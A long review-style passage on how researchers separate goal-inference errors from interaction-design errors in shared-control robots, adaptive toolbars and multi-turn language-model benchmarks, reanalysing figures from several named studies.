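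The user had said nothing false, so the remaining damage must come from elsewhere in the dialogue. Laban and colleagues found that models answer before they have the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions, and build on that answer instead of starting again. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply, did no better. Their replies were 33% longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. A translation task supports this explanation. When the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, GPT-4o translated it as well as when it had the whole document at once. Later sentences don't make an early translation wrong the way later facts about the snowballs make an early answer wrong.

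This makes the failures hard to assign to one cause. Answering too soon is an interaction-design error, since the model could have waited or asked. The model makes an inference error when it later treats the answer's guesses about what the user wants as requirements. Supplying the true request at the end cannot prevent the first error and only partly corrects the second. The robot that takes over at a belief of 0.8 has the same problem, but it does not later mistake its own movement for the user's command.

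The variation between runs supports the same conclusion. Laban and colleagues compared each model's best and worst runs on the same instruction. When models received the instruction gradually, their best runs scored only 16% lower, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could often solve a task given in pieces, but whether they did depended largely on chance, and a wrong early guess was hard to undo.

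### Is the model lost, or has it misread the user?

Laban and colleagues blame the unreliability of the models and ask developers to train it away. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, disagree. In their view, a model that guesses early is doing what its training rewards, since people prefer a provisional answer to a string of questions. The trouble is that it guesses what an average user would want. They express this as a sum over possible goals:

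P(answer | dialogue) = sum over all goals g of P(answer | g) × P(g | dialogue)

The last two factors are, in order, the ability to carry out a known goal and goal inference. Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue that in conversation the ability stays the same but the inference gets worse. If they are right, a perfect oracle should restore the full one-turn score.

That prediction depends on the formula's assumption that once the model knows the goal, the rest of the dialogue no longer affects its answer. The oracle results contradict this. Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.549 on IntentFlux when given the true request and the old dialogue, and 0.778 when given the request alone. GPT-4o showed the same pattern after the recap. The dialogue must therefore affect how well the models carry out a known goal, unless they failed to take in a request they had just read.

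Liu, Zhu and colleagues support their case with a separate module for interpreting the user, a language model they call a mediator. It reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, which is all that a second model, the assistant, sees. For each kind of task, another model derived a short set of rules for the mediator by comparing five failed conversations with the full instructions. One rule was to take facts and figures only from the user's messages and ignore the assistant's replies.

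They tested the mediator on four of the tasks from Laban and colleagues, putting the pieces in a natural order so that a jumbled sequence could not cause the failures.

| Assistant | Full instruction | Revealed gradually | Gradually, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(Liu, Zhu and colleagues report 92.7 as GPT-5.2's average for full instructions, but its four task scores average 91.1.) The mediator recovered around 60% of the loss for each model, so much of the loss can be avoided without changing the assistant. Better interpretation may not be the reason, because the mediator also removed the old dialogue, including all the assistant's premature answers.

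Comparing the two studies suggests that removing the old dialogue matters a great deal. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5 when it received a recap of the true request with the old dialogue still in view. In the other study, it scored 73.9 when it received the mediator's request, which could be wrong, without the old dialogue. The studies differ in the order of the pieces and in some of the test items, so the 7.4-point difference is only a rough guide.

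Removing the old dialogue may not be enough, however. Liu, Zhu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini a plain summary of the conversation, which raised its score only from 53.6 to 54.7. A memory system that stores and retrieves facts about the user reached 56.5. They do not say whether the summary replaced the dialogue. If it did, the mediator's advantage must lie in how it rewrites the request. An experiment could test this by giving the assistant the mediator's request with and without the old dialogue.

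The 18.5 points that the mediator does not recover for GPT-5.2 are easier to interpret, because with the mediator the assistant reads a single request, as it does in the full-instruction condition. Most of this loss should therefore come from requests that the mediator got wrong or left incomplete, which are inference errors.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues make two broader claims that the evidence does not support. The first is that the user's messages lack the information needed to identify the goal. This is true early in a conversation, but by the end the simulated user has revealed every piece, and models solve the task well when they read the same pieces as a list. The second is that larger models and better training cannot close the gap alone. Zhang and colleagues closed a good part of it, though not all, by training a 35-billion-parameter model on examples in which a stronger model kept explicit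 track of the changing request. Without any separate module, the trained model's score on IntentFlux conversations rose from 0.296 to 0.461, although its one-turn score fell slightly, from 0.745 to 0.718.

### Newer models, and zeros with another cause

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) extended the test to longer work, such as searching the web and repairing software. They built each conversation backwards from an existing task, using the last message to complete the original request and having a program generate the earlier ones. Over seven messages, the user twice adds a detail, twice changes one, and twice switches to a related task, for example from finding a restaurant to booking it.

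All nine models did worse on school maths when the problems weren't given in a single message. GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. Its losses on other tasks were smaller: from 80% to 71% on database queries, from 65% to 57% on web searches and from 86% to 80% on software repairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only two points on software repairs. The size of the loss varies a good deal with the model and the task, which counts against the claim by Liu, Zhu and colleagues that it stays roughly constant across models.

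On the software repairs, three models' scores fell to zero: GPT 5.1 from 72%, Grok 4.20 from 84% and Mistral Large 3 from 56%. These models may still have understood what the user wanted, because Tack and colleagues found in the logs that several models had used up their allowance of 100 tool calls per message. Fewer than 4% of the calls ran or edited code, and the rest searched or read files. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 were allowed 200 calls because they hit the limit more readily, and they scored 72% and 76%.

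Tack and colleagues believe that the models struggle to follow changes in what the user wants. Their main comparison cannot separate this problem from other faults, because it compares results when the complete request comes in one message with results over the whole evolving conversation. Zhang and colleagues make the same criticism, and designed IntentFlux so that following an outdated requirement would change the grade. A low score on IntentFlux still does not prove that the model followed an outdated requirement, so somebody has to read the transcript to find out.

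### Taking the user out of the task

In all these experiments the user only talks, but in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) the user must also act. For example, a customer calls a telephone company because mobile data has stopped working. The assistant can look up the account and change its settings, but only the customer can operate the phone, so the assistant may have to ask the customer to check the status bar, switch off airplane mode and report what happens. A user simulator plays the customer and controls a simulated phone, and a program checks at the end whether the phone works.

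Barres and colleagues ran 114 such tasks in three modes:

- In the default mode, the assistant talks to the customer, works out the fault and guides the repair.
- In the no-user mode, the assistant receives a written summary of the problem and of what would count as solving it. It controls the phone as well as the account, and there is no customer.
- In the oracle-plan mode, the assistant receives the exact sequence of steps for both sides, but must still get the customer to carry out their part.

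GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks in the default mode, and o4-mini solved 42%. These scores were 18 and 25 percentage points lower than in the no-user mode. Barres and colleagues attribute the drop to the need to communicate and share control. The models date from spring 2025, so their success rates are a poor guide to current assistants, but the design is still useful.

However, the no-user mode both removes the customer and gives the assistant a summary of the problem that it would otherwise have to piece together from the conversation. Some of the 18 points may come from knowing the problem and some from not having to guide anyone. A fourth mode could separate these effects by giving the assistant the summary and keeping the customer. If GPT-4.1 scored 45% in that mode, the summary would account for 11 points and removing the customer for seven. The summary's share may well be small, since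 a customer who says that mobile data has stopped working has already stated the goal, and the remaining work is mostly diagnosis.

In the oracle-plan mode, the assistant no longer has to make that diagnosis. It receives a plan, which is more than the true goal, because an assistant that knew only the goal would still have to work out how to reach it. Both models did better with the plan than in the default mode, and o4-mini gained more than GPT-4.1. An assistant that fails despite having the plan may have explained a step badly, followed the plan wrongly, or met a simulated customer who did not do as asked, but it has not misidentified the fault.

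Barres and colleagues also rewrote the company's rules as a workflow guide, with more specific steps for each kind of fault. The guide helped slightly in the default and no-user modes, but it hurt both models when they already had the correct plan. They suspect that the second set of instructions confused the models. This is a further sign that giving a language model the right answer does not ensure that the model will use it, since other text, even accurate text, can interfere. A score from an oracle condition is therefore not a firm upper limit on what the model could do with perfect knowledge.

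The customer accounts for only part of the difficulty. On short tasks, removing the customer raised the success rate by 30 to 40 percentage points. On longer tasks, the gain fell below 20 points because the models increasingly failed even without the customer. In the default mode, they solved almost no tasks that needed more than seven actions.

### When the simulated user makes the mistake

Removing the simulated customer also removes its mistakes. Barres and colleagues had two people review each conversation in a sample and mark where the simulated customer broke its instructions, misused its simulated phone or said something inconsistent. In the telephone tasks, 16% of conversations contained an error, and in 6% the error made the task impossible to complete. In two older tests, where only instructions steer the simulated customer, the corresponding rates were 40% and 12% for a shop and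 47% and 13% for an airline. Barres and colleagues credit the lower rates in the telephone tasks to the simulated phone, which limits what the customer can do and determines what it sees.

Even the lower rate, 6%, matters for the comparison between modes. If the assistant would otherwise have succeeded in every spoiled conversation, the simulator's errors would explain up to six of the 18 points that GPT-4.1 lost. The 6% comes from three conversations out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 17%.

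Other user simulators appear to follow their scripts more closely, though their jobs are simpler. Laban and colleagues inspected 200 conversations and judged that errors had spoiled about 2% of them. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 messages and found that 96 correctly made the change the script called for. In a separate audit, they recovered the intended final request for 95% of the test tasks. For the other 5%, it may be unfair to count a failure to find the request against the model.

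These audits show whether a simulated user follows the script, but a real user may behave differently. Simulated users reveal every requirement by the end of the conversation. In a study that Laban and colleagues cite, hired annotators tried to convey complete instructions through a chat window and gave the whole instruction only 34% of the time. Laban and colleagues therefore expect real conversations to go worse than their simulated ones. With real users, an assistant would often lack the information to infer the goal, and a recap of everything the user had said would not supply it.

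Simulated users are also passive. Liu, Zhu and colleagues observe that these users give the next piece of information even when the assistant has clearly assumed something wrong, and the assistant can take this as agreement. Many real users would object. In the household experiments, people worked around a helper that had the wrong goal, while the simulated resident kept competing with it. A user who says "no, that's not what I meant" could similarly stop a wrong guess before the assistant builds on it, so these benchmarks may exaggerate how long inference errors last.

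The drop from the no-user mode also depends partly on which customer the researchers simulate. Barres and colleagues gave some of their simulated customers a personality. One was an office worker at ease with phones, and another was an anxious retired librarian easily flustered by technical terms. The assistants generally solved more of the office worker's tasks than the librarian's. With customers who had no personality, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse.

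## Making the assistant's guess right or wrong on purpose

Researchers can remove inference errors with an oracle-goal condition, but they can also introduce them by deciding before each trial whether the assistant will have the right goal. In the two-cup example, where the user wants cup A, the arm might head for cup A in half of the trials and cup B in the other half. Within each half, it takes over quickly in some trials and only nudges in others. Researchers can then compare the four combinations to measure how much harm a wrong guess does under each way of helping.

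The effect of a wrong guess is harder to isolate when the errors are the algorithm's own. A goal-inference method tends to fail when the objects are close together or the user steers erratically, and both would slow the user down even if the guess were right. When the experimenter chooses which trials get a wrong guess, the wrong guesses no longer occur mainly in the difficult trials.

### An arm that favoured the nearer object

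Dragan and Srinivasa used this design in the study with eight users that produced the 16% figure. A camera tracked each user's body, and the robot moved its arm according to the pose of the user's arm. The table always held two objects, and the user had to grasp the farther one.

In the "right" trials, the robot had the correct target from the start. In the "wrong" trials, it treated whichever object was nearer to the user's current arm pose as the target. This guess was wrong until the user moved closer to the other object. It was therefore wrong at first but correctable, and the task would presumably have taken longer if the robot had stuck to it.

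Dragan and Srinivasa crossed whether the robot's guess was right with two other factors. The target was either easy to reach or at the limit of the interface's range, and the help was either timid or aggressive. The robot's confidence rose as the user's arm approached the predicted object. In the timid mode, the robot's share of control rose with its confidence but levelled off short of full control. In the aggressive mode, the robot took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. Each user did all eight combinations, for 64 trials in total.

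The average trial took about 28 seconds. Wrong guesses added 30.1 seconds, hard tasks 22.9 and aggressive help 19.4, each averaged over the other conditions. Aggressive help was slower than timid help on both easy and hard tasks when the guess was wrong. But when the guess was right, the two modes took about the same time on easy tasks, and aggressive help was faster on hard ones.

Dragan and Srinivasa had also predicted a joint effect of all three factors, with aggressive help doing best on hard tasks with a right guess and timid help doing best on easy tasks with a wrong one. This effect was not significant (p = .11). They believed that more participants would strengthen it, which is possible but unproven. One part of the prediction has firmer support, because all eight users were faster with aggressive help on hard tasks with a right guess. If the two modes were equally fast, the chance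 of this would be 1 in 256.

Users mostly preferred the faster mode (r = .66). They wanted timid help when the robot guessed wrong, and aggressive help when it guessed right and the task was hard. They disagreed when the robot guessed right on easy tasks. Some chose the timid mode there, although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control.

This pattern could reconcile two earlier studies. In 2011, You and Hauser found that users facing a complex motion problem in simulation preferred full autonomy, where they only clicked on the goal. The same year, Kim and colleagues found that people with spinal cord injuries preferred to steer an assistive robot by hand when grasping objects. Neither robot had to infer the goal, so wrong guesses can't explain the difference. Dragan and Srinivasa attribute it to task difficulty, since autonomy saved a lot of time on the first task and hardly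 any on the second. They saw the same pattern with aggressive help in their own hard and easy trials.

The explanation fits, but it came after the fact, and the earlier studies also differed in their users and robots. Someone with a spinal cord injury may value control for reasons that a group of eight students would not reveal. In the later journal version, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) conclude that arbitration should depend partly on the user, which leaves room for such differences.

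### Leaving the true goal off the list

Users of that arm could correct its guess by moving past the nearer object. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues made the error permanent by leaving the true goal out of the assistant's goal set.

Eleven people steered a simulated arm with a keyboard. In one task they moved it to a target on the robot's list. In another, the target was missing from the list. In a third, they had to pour from a cup, a skill the robot did not know, at a location it did not know either. For each task, Zurek and colleagues compared three methods. One gave no help. Another was standard blending, in which the robot takes more control as the arm nears the predicted goal. The third estimated β, the measure of diligence in the noisy-rationality model, separately for every listed goal. It then set

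user's share of control = min(1, 1/β)

using the β of the most likely goal. If the user's path looks careless under every listed goal, β is low for all of them and the user keeps full control.

When the target was on the list, this confidence-aware method did no worse than standard blending, and users needed fewer key presses and stayed closer to the intended path than with no help. When the goal or skill was missing, users needed fewer key presses (p = .0005) and strayed less from the path (p = .005) with the confidence-aware method than with standard blending. Their results were close to those with no help, because the robot no longer pulled them towards a listed goal. A better assistance policy thus removed most of the harm of an inference error, although the robot's list still lacked the correct goal.

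Judging the methods by smoothness of movement would have favored the wrong one. On the pouring task, standard blending produced the smoothest motion because it carried users to the wrong place and kept them from pouring. User ratings were little better. When the goal or skill was missing, users gave low scores both to the method that hindered them and to the one that left them alone. Scores rose only after users had demonstrated each task five times and the robot had learned it. Some of the improvement in performance at that stage could be due to practice, since the retest came last.

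People did the same task with each method, so the comparison between methods is fair. The comparison between right and wrong guesses is weaker because the listed and missing goals belonged to different tasks, and pouring is harder than reaching.

### Toolbars with a fixed hit rate

In software, researchers can set how often the assistant guesses right. Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008), in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, had 23 people find and click buttons in a modified version of Microsoft Word. An extra toolbar held copies of eight buttons that the user might need next, so a right guess let the user skip a menu. The researchers set the toolbar to include the needed button either 50% or 70% of the time.

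Gajos and colleagues varied both the accuracy and the predictability of a toolbar and tested each combination. The predictable toolbar held the eight most recently used buttons, while the unpredictable one changed at random. They achieved the intended hit rates by choosing which buttons people had to click and, for the random toolbar, which buttons it held. Ratings in the table run from 1 to 7.

| Toolbar | Hit rate | Time for one set of tasks | Toolbar used when it held the right button | Frustration | Feeling of control |
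|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 196 s | 69% | 4.23 | 3.19 |
| Random | 70% | 176 s | 89% | 2.55 | 4.27 |
| Predictable | 50% | 199 s | 73% | 3.50 | 4.41 |
| Predictable | 70% | 177 s | 84% | 2.73 | 5.05 |

Higher accuracy made people faster and less frustrated. Predictability had no significant effect on time, though it made people feel more in control. Gajos and colleagues had expected predictability to matter more than accuracy for satisfaction and toolbar use, but they concluded that in their design accuracy mattered more for use and for several of the ratings. However, there is no common scale for comparing a 20-point increase in accuracy with a switch from a random rule to an understandable one. If accuracy had risen by only five points, predictability might have mattered more.

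In *Automation Accuracy Is Good, but High Controllability May Be Better*, Roy, Zhang and Vogel (2019) varied how easily users could correct an automated result by hand, which is closer to interaction design. Their 750 online participants played a game in which they could rely on automation or do the work themselves. When correction was easy, satisfaction stayed the same even at very low accuracy. A satisfaction survey could therefore miss frequent errors in a system with good manual controls.

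Participants also strongly preferred manual control, even when the controls were very poor, although it was much slower. Roy and colleagues would have favoured the slower method if they had relied on preference alone. However, their automation produced inaccurate results, which does not necessarily mean that it inferred anyone's goal incorrectly.

### Planted mistakes in a chatbot's answers

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied the design to language models. They wrote a chatbot's answers in advance, with the help of language models, and planted mistakes in some. They gave the answers to 180 people who had to make everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. For half the participants, the chatbot first asked two clarifying questions.

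Each scenario had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with an open preference. In one part, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant could ask whether they wanted to install it themselves. The flawed answer respected that preference but gave a delivery time of two weeks. Everyone saw one correct answer and two flawed ones, each of which broke one requirement.

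Without questions, people accepted 61% of the correct answers and 39% of the flawed ones unchanged. With questions, they accepted 76% and 52%. The gap between correct and flawed answers grew only from 22 points to 24, so the questions made people more accepting but not noticeably better at telling good answers from bad. Average review time fell from 81 seconds to 55. People who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood their needs better, though their trust ratings did not differ significantly.

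People who had answered questions also accepted a flawed answer more often when the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). When they requested changes, they named the mistake in 23% of cases if it was in a part the assistant had asked about, and in 37% if it was elsewhere.

Zheng and colleagues point out that their questions changed two things at once, because the assistant both asked for a preference and then followed it in its answer. In the group without questions, scripted answers followed randomly chosen preferences, so some probably deserved rejection for that reason alone. Requests for a different option because of taste fell from 19% of answers to 11% when the assistant asked first. To isolate the effect of asking, the researchers could collect everyone's preferences on a form beforehand and use them in both groups' answers.

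It is also unclear whether the two-week delivery represents an inference error, in which the assistant failed to notice the deadline, or an execution error, in which it noticed the deadline but picked the wrong product. Because the mistake was planted, it has no underlying cause for researchers to find, unlike a real chatbot's mistake. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to mistakes, but it cannot show which part of an assistant to repair.

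The scripted assistant also could not react to participants, who wrote down what they would ask it to change but got no reply. Other researchers script less of the conversation. *ReIn* (2026), which deals with recovery from errors, scripts only the opening: a user's message, a reply in which the assistant may misunderstand the user's intent, and the user's response to it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) assigns GPT-4.5 an answer to defend, sometimes a wrong one, and leaves the arguments to the model. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) leaves the plan to the model and varies only how far users can intervene, so the errors are fully natural, but nobody controls when they occur.

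### The experimenter decides how often the assistant is wrong

Aggressive help added 19.4 seconds on average in a study where the robot's guess was wrong in half of the trials. Dragan and Srinivasa warn against concluding that timid help is better in general, because a real robot might be wrong much less often. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how the result changes with the share of wrong guesses.

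Let L be the time that aggressive help loses when the guess is wrong, and S the time it saves when the guess is right, both compared with timid help. With half of the guesses wrong, (L − S) / 2 = 19.4. At the break-even point of 16%, the losses equal the savings, so 0.16 × L = 0.84 × S. Solving the two equations gives about 48 seconds for L and 9 seconds for S. If w is the share of wrong guesses, then

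average cost of aggressive help = 48 × w − 9 × (1 − w)

At w = 0.5, this gives the 19 seconds that aggressive help added in the study. At 0.27, the share of time that the Bayesian robot in the game by Liu and colleagues held a wrong belief, aggressive help would add about six seconds. At 0.05, it would save about six. The estimates come from eight people and average over easy and hard tasks, so the exact values mean little, but whether aggressive help adds or saves time overall depends on w, which the experimenter picked.

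Two thirds of the answers in the chatbot experiment were flawed, which is also far from normal use. Suppose that only 5% were flawed, and that people accepted correct and flawed answers at the same rates as before. Clarifying questions would then raise the share of all answers that are correct and accepted from 58% to 72%, and the share that are flawed and accepted from 2.0% to 2.6%. The questions would seem worthwhile unless the flawed answers do serious damage. This calculation assumes that people would check just as carefully when mistakes are rare, but they may well check less.

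### How errors change the use of correct help

The toolbar experiment measured such a change in behaviour. When the toolbar held the right button 50% of the time (its hit rate), people used it in 71% of those cases. At a hit rate of 70%, they used it in 86%. The toolbar therefore helped with about 35% of all clicks at the lower rate and 60% at the higher one. If people had still used it in only 71% of the cases where it was right, the figure would have risen only to 49%, so roughly 11 of the 25 extra percentage points came from people using correct help more often.

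They had good reason to. Their average estimates of the toolbar's accuracy were 50% and 69%, almost exactly the true rates. Looking at the toolbar also took effort because it was far from the ordinary buttons. Eye tracking of 16 participants suggests that they looked there first less often when its accuracy was lower, 66% of the time compared with 79% when it was higher.

A similar reaction could distort the results from the robot arm, because each user met both right and wrong guesses. In *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, a shorter report of the same study, Dragan and Srinivasa mention users who stopped trusting the aggressive mode after seeing the robot be wrong, and who could not tell from its motion whether it was right. Such users may have resisted correct help in later trials, so aggressive help with a right guess could save more time when the robot rarely errs. Dragan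 and Srinivasa balanced the order of the trials, which spreads this effect across the conditions but does not remove it.

Researchers can measure the later effects of errors separately by showing people the errors first and testing their reliance afterwards. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 577 people watched an AI tool turn ten text prompts into diagrams, with one, three or five scripted failures. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new tasks, where each success would earn them $0.50. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

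More errors lowered reliance, but not by much. At these stakes, a tool that works nine times out of ten is worth $0.45 per attempt and one that works half the time is worth $0.25, so the value fell by 20 cents while the bids fell by only six cents. Participants had to write their own prompts in the second part, though, and may have doubted themselves as well as the tool. Since every group saw a tool that sometimes failed, the experiment can't show how much a single error lowers reliance.

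### Errors that are tidier than real ones

The robot arm always made the same mistake, and did so with high confidence. Its confidence depended on how close the user's arm was to the predicted object, whichever object that was. A robot that computes sound probabilities would usually be less confident when wrong, so it would take over less often. The 48-second loss was measured with a robot that was both wrong and confident.

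A simple, visible mistake is easier to correct. When the aggressive robot set off for the wrong object, users quickly moved against it, which lowered its confidence in that guess and gave them back control. They might have taken longer to notice a subtler error, such as the robot reaching for the right cup to move it out of the way when the user wants to drink from it.

Researchers sometimes choose a type of mistake because people can notice it. In a pilot study with 21 people, Zheng and colleagues planted both broken requirements and factual errors that contradicted a linked source. Six people identified the broken requirement and only one identified the factual error, so the main experiment used only broken requirements. This suited a study of how people check answers, because a drop in detection can't be measured if detection starts near zero. But real chatbots make both kinds of mistake,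 and the experiment's acceptance rates probably understate how often people accept factual errors.

Whether the pattern of errors matters is still largely an open question. Anthis and colleagues placed the failures on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams, expecting failures on simple ones to put people off more. The bids hardly differed, at $0.23 and $0.25 (p = .16). But no group saw failures without a pattern, and the tasks ran roughly from easy to hard or from hard to easy so that people could spot the pattern.

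## Keeping the goal inference and changing how the assistant acts

A scripted guess lets researchers decide how often the assistant is wrong, but it removes the real inference from the experiment. An interface ablation keeps the inference and changes what the assistant does with its estimate. In the two-cup example, two versions of the robot might both give cup A a probability of 0.8 after the same push. One then takes over the arm, while the other moves it forward between the cups until the user pushes again. If people do better with one version, the inference method alone cannot explain the difference, because both versions use the same method. The inference may still be more accurate in one version, since people steer differently when the arm moves differently.

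### One predictor, two ways of helping

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, connected one goal predictor to two ways of helping. The first, which they call blend, uses Dragan and Srinivasa's arbitration to help towards the single likeliest goal. The second, which they call policy, never picks a goal. It rates each possible movement by what it would cost on average across the goals:

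expected cost of a movement = sum over all goals g of P(g) × (cost of making the movement and then going to g in the best way)

Suppose cups A and B both stand at the far end of the table, ten seconds away, and the robot assigns them equal probability of being the one the user wants. Moving forward for a second leaves nine seconds to either cup, so the movement helps whichever cup the user wants. Once the hand is exactly between the cups, moving towards A for a second saves a second if the user wants A and wastes one if the user wants B. The robot then gains nothing on average by moving, so it waits for the user.

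Ten people with experience in robotics used both versions to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, steering with two joysticks. They were faster with policy (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021). Yet they tended to prefer blend, averaging 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blend) to 7 (policy), though that preference could be chance. They also felt more in control with blend, and this difference was statistically significant (p = 0.007). One user disliked feeling that the policy version had "a mind of its own".

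The two versions differed in more than the number of goals they helped towards. Blend also needs a measure of confidence to decide how much to help, and Javdani and colleagues took this from the distance d between the hand and the nearest target:

confidence = max(0, 1 − d / D)

Blend gives no help beyond the distance D, however sure the predictor is, while the policy version helps from the start. The experiment shows that the way of helping made a difference, but the time saved may come partly from starting earlier and partly from helping towards several goals at once. A third version that blended according to the predictor's own probabilities could separate these two effects.

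### Users who resisted the right help

Some users who preferred blend often pushed against the policy version. They might have been correcting a wrong guess, or they might have disliked how the robot moved towards the right object. To find out which, Javdani and colleagues used the recorded trials to calculate what the robot would have done at each moment if it had known the true goal. They plotted this next to the robot's actual help and the user's commands.

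Javdani and colleagues show a trial from a user who preferred blend. The user sometimes pushed against the actual help and would also have been pushing against the help calculated for the known goal, so knowing the object would not have removed the conflict. They conclude that the robot's cost function, its measure of a good movement, did not match how this user wanted to do the task. The user still finished faster with the policy version than with blend.

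This oracle-goal condition is calculated from existing data, so it requires no extra trials. But it keeps the recorded path and commands. A robot given the correct goal from the start would have put the arm somewhere else a second later, and the user might then have had no reason to push against it. The calculation is therefore most convincing for the first moments of a trial, before the two paths could have moved far apart. The plot also covers only one person's grasp of one object, so it does not show how much of the resistance across all ten users had this cause.

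The true goal in the calculation was an object, so the calculation rules out confusion about the object but not about the grasp. Javdani and colleagues list 16 hand positions for grasping a ball, and the robot heads for whichever is easiest to reach. A user who wanted to take the canteen from the side would resist a robot that was approaching it from above. That resistance comes from an interaction-design error if the goal set contains only "canteen", "block" and "cup", but from an inference error if the set contains "canteen from the side" and "canteen from above".

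### Help that comes before or after the hard part

Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) repeated the comparison on a harder task in the extended version of the work, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*. Participants used a commercial assistive arm to position a fork above one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, so users had to switch between three modes to move and turn the fork. Besides blend and policy, participants tried steering without help and a fully autonomous robot that chose the bite itself. The researchers recruited 23 people and analysed 22, with five trials for each method.

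This time users ranked policy above blend (p = 0.006), although they again felt less in control with policy. They were also faster with it and succeeded somewhat more often (p = 0.0498). Blend was not significantly faster than no help at all. It gave no assistance 69% of the time, and its first help came after 29.4 seconds on average, while the average trial with policy lasted only 18.5 seconds.

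Javdani and colleagues say that blend gave no help because the predictor could not confidently identify the goal. But blend's confidence came from the distance formula, so the lack of help may be due more to the rule for acting than to the prediction. The delay mattered because the most tedious part, turning the fork to point downwards, came first. In the grasping task, users could bring the hand close to the object themselves and let the robot turn the hand at the end. The reversal in preference fits this account, but the two studies also differed in the robot, the joystick and the users' experience.

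The camera sometimes located a bite slightly wrongly, and when users of the policy version tried to correct the fork's position, the robot kept moving it back. The robot had identified the right bite, so this was an execution error, but the way it shared control stopped users from correcting it.

Despite these differences, users' agreement that the robot had perceived their goals accurately did not differ significantly between the methods. This included the autonomous robot, which did not try to find out what they wanted. In those trials, however, users had not named a bite beforehand, so some may not have minded which one they got.

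A third experiment shows how the rule for acting can produce inference errors. A person tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped them, and the robot had to avoid the box the person was working on. Two versions of the robot used the same prediction method. One waited until its belief about the person's next box reached 50%, chose a box for itself, and then stopped watching. The other kept updating its belief and changed course when necessary. Among the 21 people whom the camera tracked properly, the robot that stopped watching came within eight centimetres of the person's hand for 0.44% of the time, and the other never did. Javdani and colleagues attribute the difference to the early commitment. A robot that commits early can keep acting on a wrong belief that a few more observations would have corrected.

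The robot that kept watching took longer, though, averaging 65.9 seconds for the whole task compared with 60.6 for the committed robot. Both versions used the same predictor, but they also used different software to plan their movements, and the committed robot's software was faster.

### A joystick that changes its meaning

Researchers can also keep the robot's assistance the same and change how it translates the user's commands into movement. In *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (Jeon, Losey and Sadigh, 2020), ten people used a two-axis joystick to cut tofu and dip a marshmallow in icing with a robot arm. With the ordinary mapping, the joystick moved the robot's hand directly. A neural network learned the other mapping from 20 minutes of demonstrations. In that mapping, the effect of a push depended on the arm's position and the robot's confidence in the goal, so the same push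 might first move the arm towards the tofu and later tilt the fork to cut it.

Jeon and colleagues tested each mapping with and without shared autonomy, for four conditions in total. Participants finished both dishes fastest and spent the least time idle when they had both the learned mapping and shared autonomy (p < .05 against each of the other three conditions). With shared autonomy and the ordinary mapping, participants tended to keep the fork in the stabbing position even when they should have been scooping.

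Turning shared autonomy on adds both the goal inference and the guidance that depends on it, so comparing performance with and without it cannot isolate the effect of either. Comparing the two mappings with shared autonomy on comes closer to an interface ablation, because the robot updates its belief with the same Bayes' rule under both.

But the rule uses the movement that the mapping decodes from the push, so a new mapping gives the same rule different evidence. The learned mapping also depends on the belief. This creates a loop, because the belief determines how the mapping decodes a push, and the rule then uses the decoded movement to update the belief.

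This loop can trap the user at the wrong goal. Jeon and colleagues showed this with simulated users who could only press left or right to choose between two coffee cups. The users first headed for the wrong cup and then changed their minds. If they changed late, the robot was already confident in the first cup, and the joystick now controlled the angle of the grasp. Neither direction moved the robot towards the other cup any more, so the users could not correct it. Jeon and colleagues then trained a mapping that kept movements towards every goal available, which let the users switch. The belief update was the same in both cases, so the change in mapping alone allowed the robot to recover from the inference error.

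The experiment with people would not have revealed such a trap. Goal accuracy improved with shared autonomy under both mappings, but the experiment measured it as the distance from the robot's hand to the closest plate, so an arm held above the wrong plate would have scored very well.

### Programming help that arrives unasked

The most direct comparison for language models comes from *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), which compares three versions of a programming assistant that used the same GPT-4 model, system prompt and settings. The first answered only when the user wrote a message or a comment in the code. The second also stepped in on its own, for example when the user ran the program, pasted several lines, finished a block of code or did nothing for 30 seconds. The third stepped in on the same occasions, but it also showed its presence with a moving cursor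 and a short status text, and let users hold separate conversations about particular lines.

Eighteen computer science students used each version for one small project. The ratings below run from 1 to 7.

| Version | Felt disrupted | Aware of what the assistant was doing | Time to take in a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on request | 1.56 | 6.56 | 34.5 s |
| Unasked | 4.61 | 4.17 | 19.8 s |
| Unasked, with visible presence and local conversations | 3.78 | 5.44 | 18.7 s |

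Unasked help clearly disrupted people more than help on request. Pu and colleagues also say that the visible presence and local conversations reduced the disruption. Participants' comments support this, but the difference between 4.61 and 3.78 was not significant (p = 0.131). With 18 people, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the experiment could just as easily have missed a real effect. Completion times did not differ significantly between the versions.

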